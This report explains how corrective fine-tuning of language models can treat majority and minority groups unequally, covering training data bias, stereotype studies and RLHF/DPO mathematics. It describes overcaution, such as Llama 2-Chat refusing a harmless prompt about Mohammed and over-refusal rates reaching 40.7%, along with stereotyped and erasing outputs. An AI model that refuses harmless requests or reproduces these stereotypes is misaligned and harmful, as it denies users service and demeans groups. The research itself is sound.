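# Does bias-mitigation fine-tuning of language models serve majority and minority groups equally?

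## What would it mean for a bias fix to serve all groups equally?

Bias-mitigation fine-tuning, or corrective fine-tuning, is further training that developers give a trained language model to reduce the offensive or stereotyped text it produces about social groups. It is common, and there is good evidence that it reduces such text on average. But an average can hide large differences between groups, and one example shows how they might arise. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained heavily for safety, to complete a harmless sentence about what John had just signed up his kids to do. The largest version completed it with an art class at the local community centre. When the name was Mohammed, it refused, saying that it could not suggest activities that promote violence.

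The refusal is polite and contains no slur, but it still ties a Muslim name to violence and leaves the user without an answer. A model can therefore produce fewer insults after a fix and still treat two groups differently.

### How developers train and correct a model

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they train the model on a huge number of examples, many of them from the internet. The resulting base model has a broad command of language, but also many of the prejudices in the text. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on additional data to suit it to a task or make it safer.

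Some fine-tuning gives the language model good answers to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one as better, and makes answers like the better one more likely. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called a reward model, on these judgements. The reward model scores answers, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs without a separate reward model. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the language model produce harmful output, to find what needs fixing.

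*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), gives an idea of how much these later stages can change. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini answered the message "What is 44:4" by telling a user named "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and one named "Anthony" about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair of answers proves little, because a chatbot's replies vary at random. But across four models and a range of tasks, the biases the study measured were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it.

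### Two kinds of harm, and two groups of people

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews how computing researchers describe the harm that algorithms do, and two of its categories matter most here. Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. A model does this when it writes about women doctors as if "doctor" by itself meant a man, and a search engine does it when it answers a search for lesbian weddings with pictures of straight ones. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another. The standard example is speech recognition, where one comparison in the review found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People for whom the software works poorly have to change how they talk, spend extra time, or do without it.

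The two harms overlap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of the poor service to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries, and argues that poor service contributes to erasure. The refusal to write about Mohammed involves both harms.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does in producing text from the effect of that text in the world, and reserve the word "harm" for the effect. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observed that few benchmarks measure the real-world disparities that generated text causes. Most count stereotyped sentences or wrong answers instead. So when a count falls by the same amount for two groups, researchers can conclude that both benefit equally only if they assume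 that each such sentence or answer does about equal damage to both.

It also matters whether the group in question is the target group, which a text is about, or the user group, to which the person using the model belongs. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user called Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily. A stereotype about Emily in the letter would harm a target group, while a more poorly written letter than another user would have received would harm a user group. Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness looked at people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. User groups matter more with chatbots, since people may use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

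A user's name or dialect is often the only clue a chatbot has to the user's group. ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations, and the chatbot Pi asks for one at the start, so researchers can send the same message under different names and compare the replies. This method isolates the effect of the name but misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

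The Llama 2 test put the name inside the sentence, so it varied the target group. It is evidence about Muslim users only if Muslims write such sentences more often than other people do. They probably do, since people write a lot about themselves and their families, but the test didn't measure this.

### What counts as a minority

A group can be a minority because it has few members, because it has little power, or because it supplies little of the text from which models learn. These do not always coincide. Women are about half the population, yet ToxiGen, a dataset for studying toxicity against minority groups, includes them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Indians in the government's categories for disadvantaged castes and tribes at 64%, or about 900 million people.

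Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters' castes and religions with the census. The culturally dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict, and asking for "a different" story only sometimes reduced the imbalance. They suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which the model turns a modest lead in the training data into near-total dominance. If they are right, a group's share of the data poorly predicts its share of the output, and adding more data about the group may not be enough to correct the imbalance.

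Caste is also an example of a group difference that the usual tests have no category for. In *Indian-BhED*, Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2023) gave models a choice between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of the same sentence, so a score of 50% means no preference. GPT-3.5 chose the stereotype in 79.5% of the Indian caste sentences and 70.5% of the Indian religion sentences, compared with 61.7% of the American race sentences and 50.9% of the American gender sentences. Testing only for American gender stereotypes would have made the model look balanced. The comparison is rough because the Indian sentences came from the research literature and consultation with experts, while the American ones came mostly from crowd workers. GPT-3.5 is also an old model now.

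*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a small audit that asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to name a person doing manual scavenging. This is the removal of human waste by hand, a job that Indian law forbids and that has historically fallen to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order. No model refused or added a warning, and Grok gave a surname associated with communities that have been forced into the work. In another test, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" while polishing an email from "a Dalit researcher". The audit is too small to show how often this happens. It suggests that the problem arises because training data seldom labels caste, so models pick it up from surnames and occupations, and because the safety benchmarks developers use follow American and European categories.

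### Three rates

Most of the evidence on safety training comes in the form of three rates:

- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.
- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer.
- The defence rate is the share of adversarial prompts (prompts that someone has designed to get past the model's safeguards) that fail to draw harmful output.

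In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no relation between how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers (a correlation of −0.032), so the more cautious models were not consistently safer. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The rates for Qwen-2.5-7B, from China, were 0.8% and 0.16%. A high refusal rate for prompts about a group is therefore no sign that the model protects that group well, because the model may refuse harmless prompts about the group and still give harmful answers about it.

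### Four readings of "equally"

Suppose a group receives *b* harmful replies per 1,000 before the fix and *a* after it. One could call the fix equal if every group gets the same absolute reduction, *b* − *a*, or the same proportional reduction, (*b* − *a*)/*b*. A more demanding standard is that every group has the same remaining harm, *a*, regardless of the reduction. One could also ask whether the fix causes refused or poor answers at the same rate for every group.

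These standards conflict when two groups start with different values of *b*, because the groups cannot then have both the same absolute reduction and the same proportional reduction unless both reductions are zero. In the following invented example, the figures are harmful replies per 1,000 to majority and minority users.

| | Majority | Minority | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
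| After the fix | 2 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Absolute reduction | 8 | 24 | | |
| Proportional reduction | 80% | 60% | | |

The majority's harm figure falls from 10 to 2, and the minority's falls from 40 to 16. The minority's reduction is three times as large in absolute terms but smaller in proportion (60% against 80%). The gap between the groups shrinks by more than half, while the ratio of minority to majority harm doubles. The minority's figure had to fall to 32 to match the majority's absolute reduction, to 8 to match its proportional reduction, and to 2 to match its remaining harm. The fix therefore more than meets the first standard but does not meet the other two.

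Public health researchers have long argued over the same arithmetic, because death rates often fall for everyone but proportionally faster for the better-off. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) reported no consensus on which measure is the most meaningful. The choice of measure also affects how readers judge a trend. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (Harper, King and Young, 2013) gave 40 students made-up death rates for two populations in which, as in the table above, the gap shrank and the ratio grew. When the students saw only the raw rates, about a third of the answers were that inequality had increased. When they also saw a graph, that share was 70% among those shown the ratio and 25% among those shown the difference.

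The ratio between the groups also depends on whether we count harmful or harmless replies. Harmless replies rise from 990 to 998 per 1,000 for the majority and from 960 to 984 for the minority, so the ratio between the groups shrinks from about 1.03 to 1.01, even though the ratio for harmful replies grows in the same data. A defence rate counts successes and a harmful compliance rate counts failures, so two teams with identical data could accurately report opposite changes in relative inequality.

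The proportional reduction is the natural measure of whether a training method works equally well on each group's problem. The absolute reduction shows for which group the method prevented the most harm. For a minority user deciding whether to trust the chatbot, the relevant number is 16.

We can't answer any of these questions from the overall average. If 90% of users belong to the majority and everyone sends the same number of messages, the average falls from 13 harmful replies per 1,000 to 3.4, which looks like a clear success, but the minority's share of all harmful replies rises from 31% to 47%. A different fix that eliminated harmful replies to the majority and cut the minority's rate only from 40 to 34 per 1,000 would produce the same average.

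Equal remaining harm has a well-known defect as a standard. A developer could meet it by letting the majority's figure rise from 2 to 16, which would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many current fairness measures permit it because they assess only how performance is distributed between groups. The standard makes sense only with some condition on the level of harm, for instance that no group ends up worse off than before.

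A bias fix can also have unequal side effects. Suppose the fix in the example also causes 4 wrongful refusals per 1,000 messages from the majority and 30 per 1,000 from the minority. The majority then gets half a wrongful refusal for each harmful reply it avoids, and the minority gets one and a quarter. A developer might defend some of the difference. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* defines fair performance as "equal, or justifiably different, across groups", and if one group attracts more abusive prompts, a safeguard strict enough to stop them will probably block more harmless ones as well. But those refusals affect people who sent harmless prompts, and many of them may belong to the group the safeguard is meant to protect.

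## Why do language models produce offensive or stereotyped text about gender, culture and religion?

Most of the bias that corrective fine-tuning has to address enters a model during pre-training, before developers show it any examples of good answers. This bias comes partly from the training task and partly from the developers' choice of text, including what they filter out.

### What next-word prediction teaches

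In pre-training, a model predicts the next word in a stretch of text by giving every possible word a probability. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

Suppose that after the words "the nurse said that", the training text continues with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. The model gets the smallest average penalty, about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), by giving "she" a probability of 0.9. Giving the two words equal probability would raise the average penalty to 0.69. Pre-training therefore pushes the model to favor whichever option is more common in the text, and the penalty is calculated the same way whether the imbalance comes from a rule of grammar or a prejudice.

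Developers can't easily remove biased text from the training data beforehand. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) point out in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* that the filtered text for OpenAI's GPT-3 came to more than 570 gigabytes, far too much for anyone to curate closely. They add that models with different designs often learn similar biases because they learn from similar text.

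How often two things appear together in text can also differ from how often they occur together in the world. If news stories mention a person's religion more often when they report an attack than when they report a bake sale, a model trained on them will learn a link between that religion and attacks, even if its members are no more violent than anyone else.

When a model writes, a setting called temperature controls how closely its choices follow the learned probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example writes "she" 90% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 99% of the time, and near 0 almost always. Developers often lower the temperature to get more predictable answers, so a strong tendency in the text can become nearly universal in the output.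 This may be part of the winner-take-all effect that Seth and colleagues suspected in GPT-4 Turbo's Indian stories.

Prompts also leave most details open. Someone who asks for a story about a wedding may not mention the couple's religion or the food, so the model has to fill them in. It will tend to choose whatever is most common in similar stories in its training text, which often reflects the majority, or at least the people who write most of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used training corpus built from a 2019 snapshot of the web. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives, since a Nigerian newspaper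 can rent space on an American server, but the imbalance is very large.

Hostile text arises in the same way. If the name of a group often appears near words about crime, a model becomes more likely to produce those words after the name, even in sentences that nobody has written before. Dodge and colleagues tried to trace one such bias to its source. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. Each question forced a choice between two ethnicities, for example whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, the model favoured "Jewish" among the most and "Arab" among the least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles.

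This is consistent with the model having learned the bias from the text. But it is a correlation for a single pair of groups, and Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link. Showing one would require changing the text, training a second model on it and comparing the two models.

### What the filters remove

Developers filter web text before training because the web is full of abuse. The makers of the C4 corpus discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of search-engine suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this filter. It removed 42% of the documents in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and 32% of those in a variety associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in the English associated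 with white Americans. One reason is that the filter removes a page containing a slur whether the writer is a Black speaker using a reclaimed word or a racist using it as abuse.

Among the identity terms checked, the blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample read by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or had nothing to do with sex, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the removed pages were sexual or offensive, and a model trained on them might have learned to associate "lesbian" with pornography. But the blocklist also removed ordinary pages by and about gay people, from which the model would have learned other associations.

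The most thorough count of the African American English (AAE) that remains in pre-training data comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which used software to estimate the variety of English in each document across 12 open corpora. The share of documents in AAE ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of only educational text that the study used as a baseline.

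The true share may be even lower. Three native speakers of AAE checked about a thousand texts from C4 that the software had flagged and found features of AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the software may also miss passages of AAE inside longer documents in mainstream English.

The AAE that C4 does contain can be a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the flagged documents shared substantial runs of words with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of AAE were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements from company accounts imitating Black slang. The native speakers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, although the three raters agreed no better than chance on this question.

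Newer filters have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English (AAE) than white mainstream English. They suggest developers have little incentive to notice, because developers choose training data to raise scores on standard benchmarks, which are unlikely to contain AAE. Adding more AAE to training data would also carry risks if the additions were more lyrics and imitations, or if developers took people's conversations without their consent.

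### Slurs, stereotypes, flattery and erasure

Some forms of biased output are much easier to find than others. Slurs and open insults are the easiest, since a word list or a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for abuse) will catch many of them. Stereotypes, which tie a group to a trait, are harder to find because they may contain no offensive words. One story about a female secretary is unobjectionable, and the stereotype shows only when someone reads a thousand stories and finds that nearly all the secretaries are women.

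Flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Jews are clever with money, are harder to catch because a person judging a single answer may see only praise. Erasure, where the model leaves a group out, gives that person no sentence to object to. For example, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from a researcher's email.

Fixing one of these problems may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The simplest way to stop a model from insulting a group is to stop it from mentioning the group, but that erases the group from the model's text. The word list used to filter C4 had a similar effect on the training data.

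### Religion: from open violence to faint praise

In the best-known early study on religion, Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 complete the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", about 13 to 15% were violent. They ran the model at a temperature of 1, so the setting did not exaggerate the model's tendency.

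The researchers counted a completion as violent if it contained any string from a list that included "shot" and "ax", so a completion about a drink or a tax form could be counted by mistake. But they used the same list for every religion, so such errors cannot easily explain a gap of about 50 points. The model was also not repeating a few memorised headlines, because the weapons and settings varied across completions. In a separate test, GPT-3 completed an analogy about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time, and one about "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

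Abid and colleagues also tried to counteract the association between Muslims and violence by putting a compliment before the prompt. Averaged over 50 positive adjectives, this reduced the share of violent completions from 66% to 46%, and the six best adjectives reduced it to 20%. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well, but "calm" made little difference. The compliments may work by changing the subject, since the model often wrote about money after "Muslims are luxurious". Other prompts could presumably still trigger the link with violence.

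OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce less toxic text and called the result InstructGPT. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the original test on InstructGPT and found few violent completions and only a weak anti-Muslim bias. When they replaced "Muslim" and the equivalent words for other religions with common names associated with each religion, violent completions became several times more frequent and the bias was clear again. The link between a religion and violence evidently extends to words that tend to appear near the religion's name, so a fix aimed at the name itself may not affect them.

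Newer models rarely write anything so crude, so researchers now look for subtler patterns. Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, studied what GPT-4 Turbo associates with Jewish names. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the researchers had the model invent 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish American men and women, such as Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson, and write a 100-word life story for each. They then deleted the names and all references to religion, and asked two language models and 378 people to rate the characters.

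The raters found the characters who originally had Jewish names more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and less likeable. Two other models, DeepSeek and Mistral, produced the same pattern. When the researchers asked for fictional characters who matched each profile, the answers for the Jewish profile included Michael Corleone and Hannibal Lecter, and those for the non-Jewish profile included Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson (Jeffay, 2026, *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*).

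Together, these traits resemble the way antisemitic propaganda has long portrayed Jews, as powerful, clever and cold. Many of the traits are complimentary individually, so a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag a story about an intelligent and efficient financial analyst. A simple count of positive and negative words can also miss the stereotype entirely; in the test by Dodge and colleagues, "Jewish" was one of the most favoured groups.

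The study's design invited stereotypes. The Jerusalem Post reports that the prompt asked the model to imagine itself as a novelist who is good at choosing names to suit a character's traits, and few users would ask for that. But anyone who asks for a story about an Ethan Katz also leaves the model to invent the character's details. People who rated the stories without seeing the names noticed the difference too, so it was present in the stories and didn't come only from the models that rated them.

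### Culture: the same model in ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on how models fill such gaps. Six of its seven authors work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so benefits if people believe models need more of it. But they have published their data and code, so others can check the results.

Twenty-three language models, most of them current in early 2026, wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as being Jewish or having a high income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model supplied the rest. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits.

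To find associations, the researchers calculated what statisticians call lift. For a fixed trait *a* and an added trait *b*, it is

Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* given *a*) / P(*b*).

If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of the Jewish ones do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Many of these were harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired, so 247 people in Britain rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

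By this standard, about 15% of the associations were harmful, and every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some examples from the analysis of all languages together:

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models showing the association (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts or creative industries | 23 |
| Jewish | Works in finance | 12 |
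| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | Works in administration | 3 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, as one would expect if they come from training data that the developers have in common, though similar fine-tuning methods could also contribute.

The harmful associations depended heavily on the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages that they connected with developing countries. In general, prompts in a language produced more harmful associations about minorities in the places where people speak it, and fewer about the majority.

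One exception was that harmful associations about Christians became more common in the seven languages where Christians are the default. Le Jeune and colleagues think this is because stories in English seldom need to mention that someone is Christian, so when a prompt does, the model tends to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant. If so, the hostility is towards a minority, even though Christians are the majority.

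The raters were all in Britain and about 90% of them were white, so they probably missed stereotypes that a reader in India or Ukraine would recognise. A high harm rating also doesn't mean the association is false, since some of these patterns exist in real populations. Lift is good at finding stereotypes, but it can miss the erasure of a group. If a model made nearly every character heterosexual regardless of the prompt, the lift for that trait would be close to 1 and the test would not detect the bias.

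### Gender: who gets which job

*StereoTales* also reports recent evidence that gender associations depend on which trait the prompt leaves open. When the prompt said that the character was a woman, only three of the 23 models gave her an administrative job often enough for the association to count. When it said that the character did administrative work and left the gender open, the models tended to make the character a woman, and this association appeared in all ten languages. The invented nurse example follows the same pattern. A test that always states the character's gender could therefore miss much of the problem.

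In many countries, most administrative workers are women, so the models are partly reproducing a real difference. All 23 models also linked non-binary people with the arts. That link is hardly insulting, but a non-binary engineer who asks a model for stories about people like themselves will seldom get one.

When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were, the models were slightly stricter than the human raters about gender and more lenient about religion, immigration status and income. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers note that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and alignment work, which would explain the stricter ratings. The models still produced the gender stereotypes in their own stories.

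Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's stereotypes can influence the people they describe. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 2,065 participants that human-like chatbots could strengthen conservative women's belief in a sexist stereotype.

### Google's answers about Algerians

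In August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches (Saliou, 2026, *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*). She first typed in French that she was alone with an Italian. The AI summary above the results recommended that she enjoy the Italian charm, but listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. She then changed "Italian" to "Algerian". By its second sentence, the new summary gave her the police's number in case she felt in danger. The video went viral, and accusations of racial bias spread through the French media, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

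The only detail about the man in either search was his nationality, so the software had to infer the situation. Neither summary contained a slur, and both mentioned safety, so either one might well have passed a check on its own. But two searches are very little evidence, and Google's summaries also draw on the web pages that a search finds, so the difference may have come partly from those pages.

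Saliou therefore tried similar prompts on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which their developers had already fine-tuned for public use. To varying degrees, each seemed to favour the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones. All three presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma, as dangerous from the start. She attributes this to a form of racism that is common but little known. If she is right, the models' training text will contain plenty of it, and the people who test the models may be less likely to look for it.

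## How does corrective fine-tuning work, and where can unequal treatment enter?

The usual methods of corrective fine-tuning all train the model on examples, and none includes a rule about treating groups equally. How much a group benefits therefore depends on how many examples mention it, what the model learns from them, and how biased the model was beforehand.

### Training on good answers

The simplest method is to write good answers and train the model on them. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI showed how few answers this can take in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive topics, wrote down the position the model should take on each, and drew up 80 questions for a professional writer to answer. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and only ten targeted topics on which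 the model had done badly. One of these ten was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the answer explained that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 80 answers, and trained control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. The corrected models had lower toxicity scores on average, and human raters who didn't know which model had written each answer found the corrected models' answers closer to the intended positions. The improvement was greatest in the largest model, which stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on most tests of ability. The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original and corrected models, so some of the benefit came from training on good prose.

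The same 80 answers did not help every group in the same way. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "Muslims are" 800 times each and looked for the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", but smaller corrected models still produced "Isil" and "Terrorism". For Jews, "Holocaust" and a derogatory term were replaced by "Intelligence", a flattering stereotype. For white people, the largest model's top word changed from "Supremacy" to "Canadians". A single top word is a crude measure, since the second most common word might be much worse, but these results are evidence that a correction can replace one association with another.

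Developers still use small, targeted datasets. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model whose safety data made up about 0.22% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its fine-tuning. Its developers built most of this data around failures in earlier Jais models and subjects that are sensitive in the region, including religion. An answer went into the religious and regional data only if two independent judge models approved it. Building data around known problems is an efficient way to fix them, but a group whose problems nobody has noticed will get few examples or none.

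Unequal treatment can also enter through the language of the examples. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found that safety data is scarcer and less thoroughly checked for languages with few digital resources. In one case, the same production process yielded more than enough Swahili data to meet the audit's threshold but too little Hausa data. The audit concludes that more checking by native speakers could close the gap.

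### Swapping group terms

A second approach edits the training text. In counterfactual data augmentation, which *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) applied to gender, software copies each sentence and swaps the gendered words, using a dictionary of pairs such as he/she and actor/actress. In an example from *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), "He is a doctor" becomes "She is a doctor". The model then trains on both the original and the copy.

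In the earlier nurse example, "she" followed "the nurse said that" 90% of the time. Adding a swapped copy of each sentence turns every 100 sentences into 200, half with "she" and half with "he". The model now gets the smallest average penalty by giving each pronoun a probability of 0.5. This method therefore has a kind of equality built in, but only for the words in the dictionary.

Naive swapping also produces nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Swapping religions is harder still, because replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false. Some groups have no convenient list of words to swap. A dialect differs in grammar as well as vocabulary, and in Indian text a surname is often the only sign of caste.

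*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods, including this one, on gender, racial and religious bias, and found that they tended to make models worse at predicting text. It also noted that much of the earlier work had dealt only with gender. Another approach is to choose training text by who wrote it. *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique* (Garimella, Mihalcea and Amarnath, 2022) found that further training on text by certain demographic groups could reduce the social biases of BERT, an early language model, against various target groups.

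### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better. Suppose a user's prompt, *x*, asks what to expect from the Muslim family moving in next door. One answer suggests going over to say hello, and the other advises keeping an eye on them. A rater prefers the friendly answer, *y*₁, to the hostile one, *y*₂.

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. Developers typically assume that a rater prefers *y*₁ with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability. This is called the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model's penalty, or loss, for the pair is

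*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

If the untrained reward model scores the friendly answer 0.2 and the hostile one 0.6, the loss is 0.91. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, the loss falls to 0.13. Scores of −3 and −5 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The reward model therefore learns from this pair that the friendly answer is better than the hostile one, but not whether the friendly answer is good.

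If developers trained the language model only to raise these scores, it might find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they also penalise it for moving too far from where it started. The aim is to maximise

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ is the reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

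π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z*(*x*) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, it cancels when we compare them:

π(*y*₁ | *x*)/π(*y*₂ | *x*) = π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₂ | *x*) × exp((*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))/β).

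Suppose the reference model was twice as likely to give the hostile answer as the friendly one. With a score difference of 2 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the friendly answer over the hostile one by e², or about 7.4, so the friendly answer becomes about 3.7 times as likely as the hostile one.

DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*). Substituting this into the reward model's loss makes *Z*(*x*) cancel again, which leaves

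*L*(DPO) = −log σ(β log(π(*y*₁ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₂ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₂ | *x*))).

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the friendly answer and halves that of the hostile one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1). The pair's weight in further training also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, because the model already ranks the two answers correctly.

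### The same correction from different starting points

The formula for π implies that groups can end up unequal even if the raters are perfectly fair. Training multiplies the reference model's odds, so an initial difference between groups carries through. Suppose another user asks the same question about a Christian family, and the reference model was already four times as likely to give the friendly answer. The raters' judgements produce the same score difference of 2. If only these two answers are possible, the results are as follows.

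| | Muslim family | Christian family |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly to hostile, before | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Friendly to hostile, after | 3.7 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Share of hostile answers, before | 67% | 20% |
| Share of hostile answers, after | 21% | 3% |

The odds of a friendly answer are eight times as high for the Christian family as for the Muslim family, both before and after training. The rate of hostile answers falls by more percentage points for the Muslim family but by a smaller proportion, as in the earlier invented example of minority and majority users. Bringing both families down to 3% would require a score difference of about 4.1 for the Muslim family. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and score differences vary from pair to pair. But a developer who wants equal remaining harm can't rely on treating every group identically in training.

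### What the preferred answers looked like

In practice the examples also differ. The best evidence on this concerns the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between pairs of its replies. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get a wider variety of conversations.

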